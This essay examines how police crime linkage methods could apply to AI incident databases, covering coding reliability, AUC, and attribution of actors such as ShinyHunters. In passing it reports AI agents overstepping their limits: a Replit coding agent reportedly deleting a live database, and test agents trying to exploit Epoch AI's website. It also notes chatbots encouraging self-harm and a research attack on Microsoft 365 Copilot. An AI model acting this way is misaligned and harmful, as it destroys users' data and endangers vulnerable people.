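# Linking AI incidents to a common actor or a common failure: what crime linkage research offers

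## How police link crimes, and why AI incidents pose a similar problem

Linking AI incidents means using two or more reports to decide whether the incidents they describe have the same source. A report is one account of an event, such as a news article or a company's filing. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or in which someone used one to cause harm. One incident may have many reports. The source can be an actor, such as a fraud ring that runs the same scam in several countries, or a failure, such as a fault in one model that several companies have built into their products.

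In November 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public collection, logged an altered video in which a Slovenian surgeon appeared to endorse a supposed remedy for parasites. Slovenia's medical chamber had seen the same surgeon's identity misused before, and it complained that unknown advertisers had often done this to other doctors in the country. The chamber's notice does not show whether one group is making all of these videos or many groups are using the same trick independently. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the videos, the products and the wording.

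Police have faced a similar problem for decades. Crime linkage is the practice of judging from behaviour whether the same offender committed two or more crimes. Analysts use it mostly when the crime scenes yield no DNA. Tonkin, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, explains that once police know several crimes form a series, meaning a set that shares one source, they can pool the evidence from every scene and merge teams that would otherwise work separately.

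### How analysts link crimes

In the United Kingdom, the National Crime Agency's Serious Crime Analysis Section looks for serial rapists and murderers. Crime analysts elsewhere in the police also link crimes, but according to Tonkin, many have no software for it and search thousands of records by hand.

Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, describe the usual procedure. An analyst studies one crime, the index offence, and lists the behaviours that the offender seems likely to repeat. The analyst then searches a database for other crimes that show those behaviours and reads each case to decide whether it belongs with the first. The analyst also considers place and time, because crimes in one series tend to be close together in both. Lima and Karabiyik (2024), in *Advancing Crime Linkage Analysis with Machine Learning*, call this procedure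 reactive linkage. Proactive linkage has no index offence, and the analyst or a program sorts a whole database into likely series.

The judgement rests on two principles. Behavioural consistency is how similarly one actor behaves from one act to the next. Behavioural distinctiveness is how much one actor's behaviour differs from that of others who commit similar acts. Analysts need both, because if a burglar always enters by the back door but most other burglars do too, analysts can't use that habit to tell the burglar apart from the others.

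Police built the large databases because agencies working on related cases often did not talk to each other, a problem criminologists named "linkage blindness". The FBI set up its Violent Criminal Apprehension Program in 1985 to reduce it, according to *Computerized Crime Linkage Systems* (Bennell, Snook and colleagues, 2012). Other systems followed, and the most widely used is ViCLAS, the Violent Crime Linkage Analysis System. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police developed it in 1991, according to its *Violent Crime Linkage Analysis System Centre* page. Countries that have adopted it include Belgium, France, Germany, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

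ViCLAS takes in all homicides and sexual assaults, solved or unsolved, including attempts. The RCMP's *Violent Crime Linkage Analysis System* page also lists abductions by anyone other than a parent, the luring of children, and disappearances where police suspect foul play. In 2012 the booklet that investigators filled in for each case ran to 38 pages and 156 questions about the victim, the offender and the offence. The system held more than 400,000 cases by February 2012 and cost $12 million to $15 million a year, according to Blue Line's *Researchers question effectiveness of violence database* (2012). *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* (Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 22,282 offences from the British database, each reduced to 446 yes-or-no features. Some features describe what the offender did, such as using a weapon or making threats. Others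 describe the type of place, the time of day or the victim's characteristics.

After an officer has coded a case, someone checks the coding and enters it into ViCLAS, and a trained specialist searches for matches. The specialist tells the investigators in charge about any possible link, and they try to confirm it or rule it out.

### Hits, false alarms and the AUC

*Linking crimes using behavioural clues* (Bennell, Mugford and colleagues, 2014) treats linkage as a yes-or-no decision about a pair of crimes, with four possible outcomes. A hit is a link between two crimes by the same offender, and a miss is a failure to link such crimes. A false alarm is a link between crimes by different offenders, and a correct rejection is a decision not to link them. Counting these outcomes requires ground truth, meaning independent proof, such as DNA, of which crimes share an offender.

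Suppose a method gives every pair of incidents a similarity score between 0 and 1, and we know whether nine of the pairs share a source. The four that do, called linked pairs, score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The five unlinked pairs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If the method links every pair that scores 0.5 or more, the counts are as follows.

| | Method links the pair | Method leaves it apart |
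|---|---|---|
| Same source | 3 hits | 1 miss |
| Different sources | 1 false alarm | 4 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of linked pairs that the method identifies as linked, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of unlinked pairs that it identifies as linked, here 1 out of 5, or 20%. Both depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.25 identifies the fourth linked pair and raises the hit rate to 100%, but it also mislabels a second unlinked pair and doubles the false alarm rate to 40%.

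Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare methods without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random linked pair scores as more similar than a random unlinked pair. In the example, there are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to compare a linked pair with an unlinked one. The linked pair scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Under a common convention that goes back to the psychologist John Swets, values from 0.5 to 0.7 count as low accuracy, from 0.7 to 0.9 as moderate and above 0.9 as high.

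The AUC hardly changes with the base rate, the share of compared pairs that are linked, so it is convenient for comparing studies of different crimes. For the same reason, a method can have a respectable AUC and still get many of its links wrong when linked pairs are rare.

### Who keeps records of AI incidents

Three public databases collect AI incidents, and all rely largely on news coverage, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors attach each report to a numbered incident, and by mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1828. The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. The AIAAIC Repository covers algorithmic and automated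 systems as well as AI.

These collections are much smaller than ViCLAS, and how people build them affects which links a search would find. The OECD's monitor processes news in a four-day window, so an incident that stays in the news for months can become several entries (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). Editors at the AI Incident Database, by contrast, sometimes file closely related events under one title because the press treated them as one story. Atherton (2026), who writes that database's periodic roundups, cautions that some of the 148 incident numbers it issued between May and July 2026 came from reviewing older coverage or from systematic searches. The batch also included a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo. A cluster of similar entries can therefore reflect what an editor searched for.

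AI companies hold a different kind of record, because they can see what people do with their models. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a team of investigators finds misuse through automated detection tools, tips from partners and public information. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team then reconstructs what the actor did, identifies the actor where the evidence allows, bans the accounts involved and shares what it has learned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations and fraud. A separate Anthropic analysis used summaries of the activity on 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. One person can hold several accounts, so the number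 of actors may be much smaller than 832, and finding it would require linking the accounts that belong to the same actor.

OpenAI publishes similar case studies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that some actors use different AI models at different points in their work, so each company may see only part of what an actor does. Outsiders see even less because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) stresses, they cannot analyse incident reports that developers keep private. The term "linkage blindness" originally described police agencies in much the same position.

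### The argument for borrowing the method

The case for applying crime linkage to AI incidents has four premises.

1. People record incidents accurately, and in a form that allows comparison.
2. Sources repeat themselves, so that two incidents from one source resemble each other.
3. Sources differ from one another, so that incidents from separate sources resemble each other less.
4. Analysts or algorithms can turn these regularities into correct links.

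If all four hold, someone with only the records can judge which incidents share a source and be right often enough to be useful.

The premises adapt four assumptions that Bennell and colleagues found behind every computerised linkage system in their 2012 review: people code the data reliably, the data are accurate, serial offenders are consistent and distinctive, and analysts can use the data to link crimes. The premise about recording combines reliability and accuracy. Consistency and distinctiveness are separate premises because either can fail without the other, and their failures lead to different errors. The method misses links if sources do not repeat their behaviour and produces false alarms if they all behave alike.

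The review concluded that none of the four assumptions had compelling empirical support, largely because tests were missing. Nobody had checked whether the stored data were accurate, and in the only two studies of coding, police officers disagreed more often than they agreed about what a case contained. Most research on violent offenders had found low to moderate consistency. The review identified no study that had measured how accurately trained linkage analysts link crimes.

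The nearest evidence on that last point was discouraging, though it came from people without the training. In one British experiment, 32 detectives read descriptions of 12 sexual attacks by four offenders. Of the 12 possible correct links, detectives most often found three. The highest score was eight, which three detectives reached. In a later experiment with 38 pairs of burglaries, university students did better than police professionals, and statistical models tended to do better than people. The participants had put too much weight on features of the break-ins that did little to distinguish one burglar from another. Both tasks were artificial, and a trained analyst with a full case file might do better, but no one had yet demonstrated this.

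The evidence on consistency and distinctiveness has grown since. The 2014 review by Bennell and colleagues covered 19 studies with 146 AUCs. It found moderate accuracy in most cases, although individual values ranged from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.96. Woodhams and colleagues now write that research generally supports both principles, and Tonkin credits the statistical methods with high accuracy. However, Woodhams and Tonkin both work on linkage software for the National Crime Agency, so they have a stake in the answer. The samples in the 2014 review were also modest, from 86 crimes in a small study to 386 in a large one, whereas the British database of sexual offences by strangers holds about 37,000 cases. Still, "no compelling support" is too harsh a description of the current evidence for the two principles, at least for crime.

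It is less clear how much of this carries over to AI incidents, because some of the best evidence for linking crimes is geographical. Lima and Karabiyik note studies in which the distance between crimes was better than the offender's methods at linking them. *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage* (2014) relays one explanation, that police record locations more accurately than most other details. An online scam or a chatbot's dangerous advice often has no clear physical location, so an analyst would have to rely on the weaker clues.

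Those clues may also be missing. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that AI agents being tested by another firm had tried to exploit its website. Epoch AI reasonably left out the names of the models because it had not verified them, but someone tracing a common fault would want those names first.

The reasons for expecting repetition also differ between the two kinds of source. Psychologists expect offenders to repeat themselves because people have stable preferences, though circumstances can override them. The same reasoning applies to a fraud ring that uses AI, because it consists of people. A faulty model has no such preferences. If it fails twice in the same way, the cause is its training or the software around it, and research on burglars doesn't show how regular such failures are.

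### What researchers have tried

No published study appears to have applied crime linkage to AI incidents. A University of Birmingham bibliography of linkage research, with entries up to 2020, lists more than a hundred works on burglary, robbery, arson, sexual offences and homicide, a few on online activity, and none on AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (July 2026) still described incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and said that looking for patterns across incidents may help.

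The closest work on AI deals with duplicates. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports and 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database to build a system that ranks existing incidents by how similar their text is to a new report. The system helps editors see when two articles describe the same event, so it should keep two separate scams apart even if the same ring ran both. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes a similar exercise, in which a language model helped pool the three public databases into 1,901 incidents. The model was instructed to keep records apart when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident."

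Work on cybercrime addresses the question more directly. Mouchoux and Moerman (2024), in *To Change Or To Stick*, collected 17,153 articles about known hacking groups, extracted the techniques described in each, and looked for techniques that the same group tended to use together. The five groups they compared had little overlap in these combinations, which is some evidence that the combinations are distinctive. The study ignored the order of events, so it cannot show that a group kept its habits over time. It also used only articles that already named a single group, so it did not test the harder task of linking two attacks by unknown attackers. Investigators may have based some of those attributions on the same techniques that the study analyzed.

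In *Using computed similarity of distinctive digital traces to evaluate non-obvious links*, Bollé and Casey (2018) worked with 207 cases from the state police in Geneva, most of them online frauds. Fraudsters often change their email addresses, so the program looked for addresses that were nearly the same. It flagged 597 pairs, but a manual check found that only 40 were truly similar. The other 557 were false alarms, a rate of only 3.6% across 15,400 comparisons. Bollé and Casey had set the similarity threshold low to avoid missing relevant links, and they considered the rate reasonable for a collection of moderate size, though perhaps too high for a larger one. Similar addresses may also belong to unrelated fraudsters who both used the name of a well-known company. Bollé and Casey therefore treat every match as a hypothesis that an investigator must test against the other evidence in both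 cases.

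## Same event, same actor, same cause

People who call two cases "linked" may mean different things. Two news articles may describe the same fraud, one ring may have committed two frauds, or two unconnected rings may have tricked the same bank because its identity check has a flaw. An investigator needs different evidence to establish each kind of link and would respond differently to each.

Two reports cover the same event when they describe one occurrence. Two incidents have the same actor when one person or group was responsible for both, and the same cause when one fault in a model, product or practice contributed to both.

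| Relation | What it connects | Example | What an investigator does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same event | Two reports | A news story and a court filing about one crash | Counts one incident |
| Same actor | Two incidents | One ring runs a scam in two countries | Pools the evidence against the ring |
| Same cause | Two incidents | One model's fault appears in two products | Looks for a repair that covers both |

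Two incidents have the same cause only if the same fault produced both, not just the same kind of fault. Language models from two developers may both invent court cases, but repairing one model will not stop the other from inventing them. If two legal research products run on the same model, one repair may help both.

Incidents can share an actor without sharing a cause, and vice versa. A fraud ring may switch from one AI model to another and exploit a different weakness each time. The altered videos of Slovenian doctors may come from unrelated advertisers, but if one platform accepted all their advertisements without checking them, that failure to check would be a common cause. The earlier studies also looked for different things. Russo and colleagues built their system to find reports of the same event, while Bollé and Casey compared email addresses to look for the same actor.

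### When links can form a chain

Investigators who have linked many pairs usually want to combine them into groups. The obvious way is to chain the pairs, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three go in the same group. A relation that always allows this is called transitive.

The same-event relation is transitive as long as each report describes only one event. If articles A and B describe the same crash, and B and C describe the same crash, then A and C do too. This fails when B is a feature article about several crashes, because B then matches reports of each one, and linking through B groups reports of different crashes together. Someone has to separate the events in such an article before using it to link other reports.

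The links also have to be correct. Suppose a database holds five reports of one crash and four of another. If one report from each group is linked by mistake, chaining merges the groups and produces 5 × 4 = 20 wrong pairs.

The "same actor" relation is transitive when the actor is one individual, but it may not be when the actors are groups, because groups can overlap. Suppose Ana and Ben commit fraud A, Ben and Carl commit fraud B, and Carl commits fraud C alone. Ben connects A to B, and Carl connects B to C, but nobody took part in both A and C. An analyst who used these links to attribute all three frauds to one group would report a three-person ring that may never have existed.

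Two incidents that each share a cause with a third often don't share a cause with each other, because most incidents have several causes. To decide whether AI played a part in an incident, editors at the AI Incident Database use a "but-for" test, in which they consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The system doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one, and a careless operator or a missing safety check can also pass the test.

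Three invented incidents show how chaining links between incidents can mislead. In A, a shop's automatic door locks out a customer after face-matching model X falsely matches the customer to a thief. In B, police arrest the wrong person after a false match from X, and nobody checks the person's alibi. In C, police elsewhere arrest the wrong person after a false match from a different model, Y, and again nobody checks the alibi. A and B share the fault in X. B and C share the practice of arresting people on a match alone. A and C share neither, so an investigator who linked them through B would wrongly blame X for the arrest in C.

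Naming the cause before forming the group avoids this problem. "Involved the fault in X" picks out A and B, while "involved an arrest on a match alone" picks out B and C. Incident B belongs to both groups, so a database that allows each incident only one group number would lose one of B's two causes. Labels that can overlap suit the problem better.

### Reports, incidents and variants

Editors at the AI Incident Database record reports and incidents separately. Under Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 rules, a report is a piece of evidence, and an incident ID is a short account of an event that the editors write themselves. If a second newspaper covers the event or a victim sues, editors attach the new document to the existing ID. In one of their examples, a local news report about a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance belongs to the same incident as a regulator's later investigation of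 the obstruction. The database had collected 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

Editors also need a way to handle recurring failures. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) considers the facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. If someone reported every misidentification, each would be a separate event, but editors could not write a full record for all of them. The paper proposes recording such events as variants. A variant is an incident with the same causative factors and AI systems as a known incident, and with similar harms. It would take the number of the original incident followed by a number of its own.

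This comes close to same cause, but its purpose was to save labour, and editors can file a variant without investigating what went wrong. The definition has also loosened since 2022, when a variant had to share the "same causative factors" as the original. The 2026 guide requires only "substantially similar" ones. If each case is matched to the previous one, small differences can add up. Comparing every variant with the original limits that drift, but two variants may still resemble the original in different ways and have little in common with each other.

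The requirement that both incidents involve the same system is also hard to apply. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its interface, its data and the people who operate it. Two companies' products could therefore count as different systems even if they run on the same model, and an editor might not file their failures as variants even if the model caused both. The editor often would not know that the products shared a model, and the guide rightly warns against guessing the developer. An editor could also make the opposite mistake, because a product may keep its name from 2022 to 2026 while its developer replaces most of the technology inside it.

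When the system is unknown or the mechanisms differ, editors can mark two records as related incidents. This link covers a shared actor, mechanism, campaign, lawsuit or response, so it does not prove a common actor. Atherton and McGregor caution that it does not prove a common cause either. Using all the related pairs as ground truth for testing a linkage method would mix pairs that share an offender with pairs that share only a lawsuit.

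The database records actors in a field for the alleged deployer, meaning whoever used or operated the system. If nobody knows who that was, editors may enter a class such as "scammers". Two incidents with that label share a type of offender, which is a far weaker link than sharing the same offender. When editors can name a particular ring, its page in the database groups its incidents, but only because someone else has already worked out who was responsible.

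### Cases that editors found hard to classify

Even "same event" can be hard to apply, because it depends on where one event ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and identifies the kinds that gave editors the most trouble.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident or record each family's case separately. One incident offers no pairs to compare, whereas a hundred families would give 4,950 pairs, all with a common cause. A linkage method could score very well on those pairs because they would be easy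 to link.

Disinformation campaigns raise a similar problem, because they run for months and keep changing. Paeth and colleagues note that a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had enough coverage for its own incident ID. When editors recorded the alleged use of AI to spread Russian disinformation in Latin America, they had to describe the wider operation, partly because journalists had merged the individual episodes into one story. Atherton and McGregor now allow editors to log a campaign as one incident and an episode within it as another, and one report may support both. An analyst could not properly answer yes or no if asked whether the two records describe the same event, because one event is part of the other.

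Some harms have no separate occurrences. For example, the database includes an allegation that YouTube disproportionately recommended claims of election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The alleged harm is a pattern across many users and may not be visible in what any one of them saw. Paeth and colleagues think such incidents may be the hardest to compare with others.

Incidents that involve the same product may not share a fault. One Tesla entry concerns sudden braking that allegedly caused a pile-up in a tunnel, and another concerns driver-assistance software that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Reports of many other crashes lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another, and investigators group them together. Such a group can be a sensible place to start an investigation, but it is weak evidence of a single fault.

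Better reporting would not remove all the uncertainty. Outsiders seldom know a model's exact version or configuration, and developers may lack the logs. The but-for test also depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. Some researchers who annotate the database therefore mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Anyone using these labels to link incidents should keep the distinction, because when two incidents have the same potential cause, a shared cause is still only a hypothesis, and proving it takes a different kind of evidence.

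### How the OECD monitor groups news articles

The OECD's monitor uses software to make decisions that editors at the AI Incident Database make by hand. It starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. About 1,000 clusters a day concern AI, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

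Language models then classify each cluster, first from a summary and then from its individual articles. If the classifications differ between articles, the software uses the most common one. Next, it finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest to the cluster's. A language model decides whether the cluster belongs with any of them. If not, the cluster becomes a new entry.

The monitor adds articles to an entry for four days after the event first appears. The OECD acknowledges that articles published later are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". If a chatbot user dies in March, the family sues in August and the company settles the following January, one death could become three entries. The comparison with existing summaries should catch some of these repeats, but a story about a settlement may share little wording with a summary written in the week of the death.

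*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that the monitor held 14,530 entries (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards) when the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. Its case study searched both for cases in the United States where chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The monitor returned 77 matching entries for 2025 and eight for 2024. Removing duplicates and articles that described a general pattern left three individual cases for 2025 and one for 2024.

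The case study does not break down the removed entries, so the effect of the four-day window alone is unknown. Only six of the AI Incident Database's 12 matches for 2025 were individual cases. Three others were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts, such as a company's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

Duplicate reports inflate the count of incidents, and they distort linkage even more. An analyst searching the 77 entries for a common cause would find some pairs with the same chatbot, the same city and a victim of the same age. Those pairs would look like strong evidence of a series, but each would be two reports of one death. Analysts therefore have to merge reports of the same event before they look for a shared actor or cause.

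### ShinyHunters: one actor or several?

The same-actor relation is less simple than it looks when the actor is a loose criminal group. The name ShinyHunters is associated with large data thefts in which the thieves threaten to publish the data unless the victim pays. In September 2026 Anthropic described several clusters of such activity on its platform and suspected that the operators were ShinyHunters affiliates. It gave them a single label, GTG-50014, in which GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's internal designation for an actor that abuses AI.

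The operators worked in different ways. One French speaker ran an automated system for collecting login credentials and an online shop for stolen payment card details. Another affiliate appeared to specialise in breaking into software suppliers to reach their customers' data. Anthropic acknowledged that the affiliates appeared disparate and seemed to have their own tools and workflows, but concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were all part of one operation.

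On behaviour alone, this argument is weak. The clusters shared a general sequence, from harvesting credentials to extortion, but Anthropic notes that many criminals were already stealing data for sale and extortion before they had AI, so unrelated thieves would also fit it. The clusters differed in their more specific habits, which might have linked the operators if they had matched. Sophistication is no longer much help either, because Anthropic finds that AI has made it an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation. The company can see account activity that outsiders cannot, so it may have had stronger grounds for its conclusion than the resemblance it cites.

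Google's analysts have divided the activity more finely, tracking one set of data thefts as UNC6040 and the extortion that followed, sometimes months later, as UNC6240. The extortionists consistently claimed to be ShinyHunters, but Google did not take this as proof that they were also the thieves. In January 2026, Google's security subsidiary Mandiant was tracking a new wave of attacks as three clusters, UNC6661, UNC6671 and UNC6240 (The Hacker News, 2026). Mandiant kept them separate to distinguish changing partnerships from possible impersonation, according to TechNadu's *Mandiant Reports ShinyHunters Extortion Tactics, Vishing, and SSO Compromise Target Cloud Environments*. Mandiant also uses the phrase "ShinyHunters-branded extortion", which leaves open who is using the brand.

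The FBI describes ShinyHunters as a group. In September 2026, after Dutch police arrested an alleged leader, the FBI urged other members to come forward (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FBI warns ShinyHunters members to come forward after alleged leader's arrest*). It attributed over 140 breaches to the group and estimated that victims had paid it $70 million or more (Ticong, 2026, *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches*).

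These accounts can all be right, because they describe the actor at different levels. Several people carried out the attacks. They probably belonged to some kind of common organisation, since the FBI alleges a leader and members and Anthropic reached a similar view from its own data, but it is much less clear how tightly it was organised. A shared method would not establish even a loose organisation. Nor would a shared name, because anyone can sign an extortion demand "ShinyHunters". Better evidence would be that the operators divided the proceeds, handed stolen access to one another or took instructions from the same person.

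Anyone who claims that two incidents have the same actor should therefore specify whether they mean the same individual or the same organisation. The distinction also affects chaining, because links through an affiliate who works for two extortion groups would merge the groups and everyone in them.

### The relation that crime linkage was built for

Crime linkage was built to find crimes committed by the same actor, usually one individual. Its central assumption is that a person behaves consistently from one crime to the next, and the usual check on its results is DNA, which identifies a person. Analysts seldom have to decide whether two reports describe the same event, because investigators complete one ViCLAS booklet for each case. AI incident databases start from news articles, so their maintainers have to work out which articles describe the same event.

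A common cause can mislead someone looking for a common actor. If the same defective brand of lock gave way in two burglaries, they would look alike whoever committed them, and an analyst who ignored the lock might attribute both to one burglar. Incidents involving the same AI product can also resemble each other because of a shared defect. The resemblance helps an engineer look for that defect, but it may not be evidence of a common actor.

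How well a method appears to work also depends on whether researchers define the actor as an individual or a group. Suppose three affiliates of one group each carry out four attacks, making 12 incidents and 66 possible pairs. Each affiliate accounts for six pairs, so 18 pairs share an individual, while all 66 share the group. A method that linked those 18 pairs and no others would have a hit rate of 100% if the aim was to find individuals, but only 27% if the aim was to find the group.

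## Recording incidents so that they can be compared

Linking AI incidents assumes that people record them accurately and in a form that allows comparison. An analyst can compare two incidents only on features that someone looked for in both and recorded by the same rules. For example, one report of a phone fraud may mention a cloned voice while another doesn't mention the voice at all. The second caller may have used a natural voice, or the journalist who wrote the second report may not have asked. Even if both reports mention cloning, one person may file it under "impersonation" and another under "synthetic media", and a program comparing the labels would wrongly count this as a difference between the incidents.

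In research, coding means turning a description into fixed labels. Researchers test it by having two people code the same cases separately and measuring how often their labels match, which is called inter-rater agreement. Low agreement shows that many of the labels are wrong or that the question was unclear, but labels can also be wrong when agreement is high, because both coders can make the same mistake.

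### Three ways to measure agreement

Suppose two coders read 100 incident reports and record whether the AI system acted without a person's approval.

| | Coder B says yes | Coder B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Coder A says no | 5 | 85 |

The coders agree on 90 reports out of 100. But each of them says "no" 90% of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. Both would say "yes" to 1% of the reports (0.1 × 0.1) and "no" to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), an expected agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

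κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly called "substantial" agreement, and higher values "almost perfect". A related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, also handles missing answers, and researchers usually want it to reach at least 0.80.

Occurrence agreement leaves out the reports where both coders said "no". Of the 15 reports where at least one coder said "yes", both said "yes" to five, which gives 33%. This measure suits crime linkage because most of the behaviours listed on a long form do not occur in any given crime, and analysts search for the ones that do.

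### How far police officers agree

In 2008 Martineau and Corey gave 237 police officers a two-page summary of either a sexual assault or a homicide and asked them to complete a ViCLAS booklet using the official guide. The officers agreed on 88% of the coding for the assault and 79% for the homicide. Martineau and Corey concluded that ViCLAS data were probably reliable.

Most of that agreement was about things that had not happened. As Bennell and colleagues explain in their 2012 review, if a form lists ten weapons and two officers each choose a different one, they still agree about the other eight and score 80%. Occurrence agreement was only 25% for the assault and 38% for the homicide.

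Snook, Luther and colleagues (2012) set a more realistic task in *The Violent Crime Linkage Analysis System*. Ten Canadian investigators read the file of a solved case of forcible confinement and sexual assault, including a 29-page interview with the victim, and completed the booklet as they would after their own investigation. Occurrence agreement averaged 31% across 106 questions and ranged from 2% for questions about weapons to 63% for administrative ones.

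Only 11 questions reached 80% agreement, the usual minimum in research. They included questions about the offender's gender, hair colour and language, which many offenders share. Agreement was below 25% on details that might distinguish an offender, such as the kind of deception used and whether the offender had targeted the victim.

The officers disagreed because they read the case differently. Errors in copying their answers don't explain the disagreement, since the average kappa was 0.95 when a second researcher coded the completed booklets.

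A simple model suggests how much this could harm linkage. Suppose officers never record a behaviour that didn't happen, but each independently misses 53% of those that did. Two officers would then both record a given behaviour 22% of the time (0.47 × 0.47), and at least one would do so 72% of the time, giving an occurrence agreement of 31%, as in the experiment. If an offender did the same thing in two crimes and a different officer coded each, the database would show the repetition only 22% of the time.

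The RCMP disputed the criticism. In *Dedicated to research*, Wilson (2012), then the inspector in charge of ViCLAS in Ottawa, objected that the participants in both studies had nothing at stake and had not investigated the case themselves. Investigators remember details that are not in the file, and several people check each booklet before it enters the database. The RCMP had also cut the booklet from 263 questions to 156.

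Wilson has a point about first-hand knowledge, because whether an offender targeted the victim may be obvious to the investigating officer. But details that exist only in an officer's memory are hard for others to check. The conditions were not unusually harsh either. Six of the ten officers had never been trained to complete the booklet and only one knew that the guide existed, but nine had completed booklets before.

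The exact percentages are less reliable, since they come from ten people and one case. Agreement about weapons was above 80% in the earlier study and 2% in this one, so the choice of case matters a great deal.

### Why trained researchers agree more

*Linking serial sexual offences* (Woodhams, Tonkin and colleagues, 2019) reported much better agreement between coders. Two experienced coders each coded the same 20 South African case files for yes-or-no features from a codebook shared by five countries. Of the 70 features that at least one coder marked as present in at least one case, they agreed perfectly on 52, and no kappa was below 0.74.

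The researchers agreed perfectly on 52 of 70 features, whereas the police officers reached at least 80% agreement on only 11 of 106 questions. Kappas and occurrence percentages are not directly comparable, but perfect agreement means the same thing on both scales.

The researchers had an easier task in some respects. Their features were all yes-or-no, while the booklet includes some open questions. Snook and colleagues counted each distinct answer to an open question separately. The two coders also belonged to the same research team, and their 20 cases came from just five series. People who had never worked together would probably agree less, even with the same codebook.

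British practice resembles the researchers' method more than the Canadian officers'. *Testing the Assumptions of Crime Linkage with Stranger Sex Offenses* (Slater, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2015) reports that the Serious Crime Analysis Section trains its coders for several months before they work alone. When a case raises a question that the guide doesn't cover, an experienced team decides the answer and records it. An analyst then checks each entry against the case details. Slater and colleagues received data that the section had already coded, so they could not measure how well its coders agree. The procedure is still a sensible model for recording AI incidents, because it addresses vague questions, untrained coders and forgotten decisions, which are the most likely sources of disagreement.

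### What AI incident records contain

The AI Incident Database records basic fields, such as the alleged deployer, and hosts several taxonomies rather than imposing one coding scheme. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* divides these taxonomies into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify the harm.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers what the system was for, what technology it used and what may have gone wrong. The CSET taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which catalogues AI risks, has two taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy sorts harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

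Harm labels do little to help an analyst find a common fault, because many different face-matching models can cause a wrongful arrest. The MIT causal labels are too broad to single out a fault, so GMF is the most useful of these taxonomies for this purpose.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies the MIT taxonomies to reports in the AI Incident Database. A language model classifies the incidents, rates the severity of ten kinds of harm and gives a confidence level. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version in which each harm has direct, indirect and inferred ratings, so each incident has 30 severity ratings. It also includes notes on missing information. Of 1,498 incidents, 567 are classified under malicious actors, but this label doesn't identify the actor involved.

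*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what linkage needs, at least for failures. It began with 602 candidate records about AI agents, systems that act through tools or with delegated authority. Merging duplicates left 487, the latest from September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting verbatim quotation. Fields describe the kind of system, how independently it acted, what triggered the event, what followed and which safeguards the source mentions. The registry also separates real harm from demonstrations. A coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database counts as real harm, while a researchers' attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

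The registry is less suited to finding fraud rings. It excludes deepfakes, so the altered videos of Slovenian doctors would not qualify. It also enters a whole campaign as one record, so an analyst has no separate incidents to compare.

### How far coders of AI incidents agree

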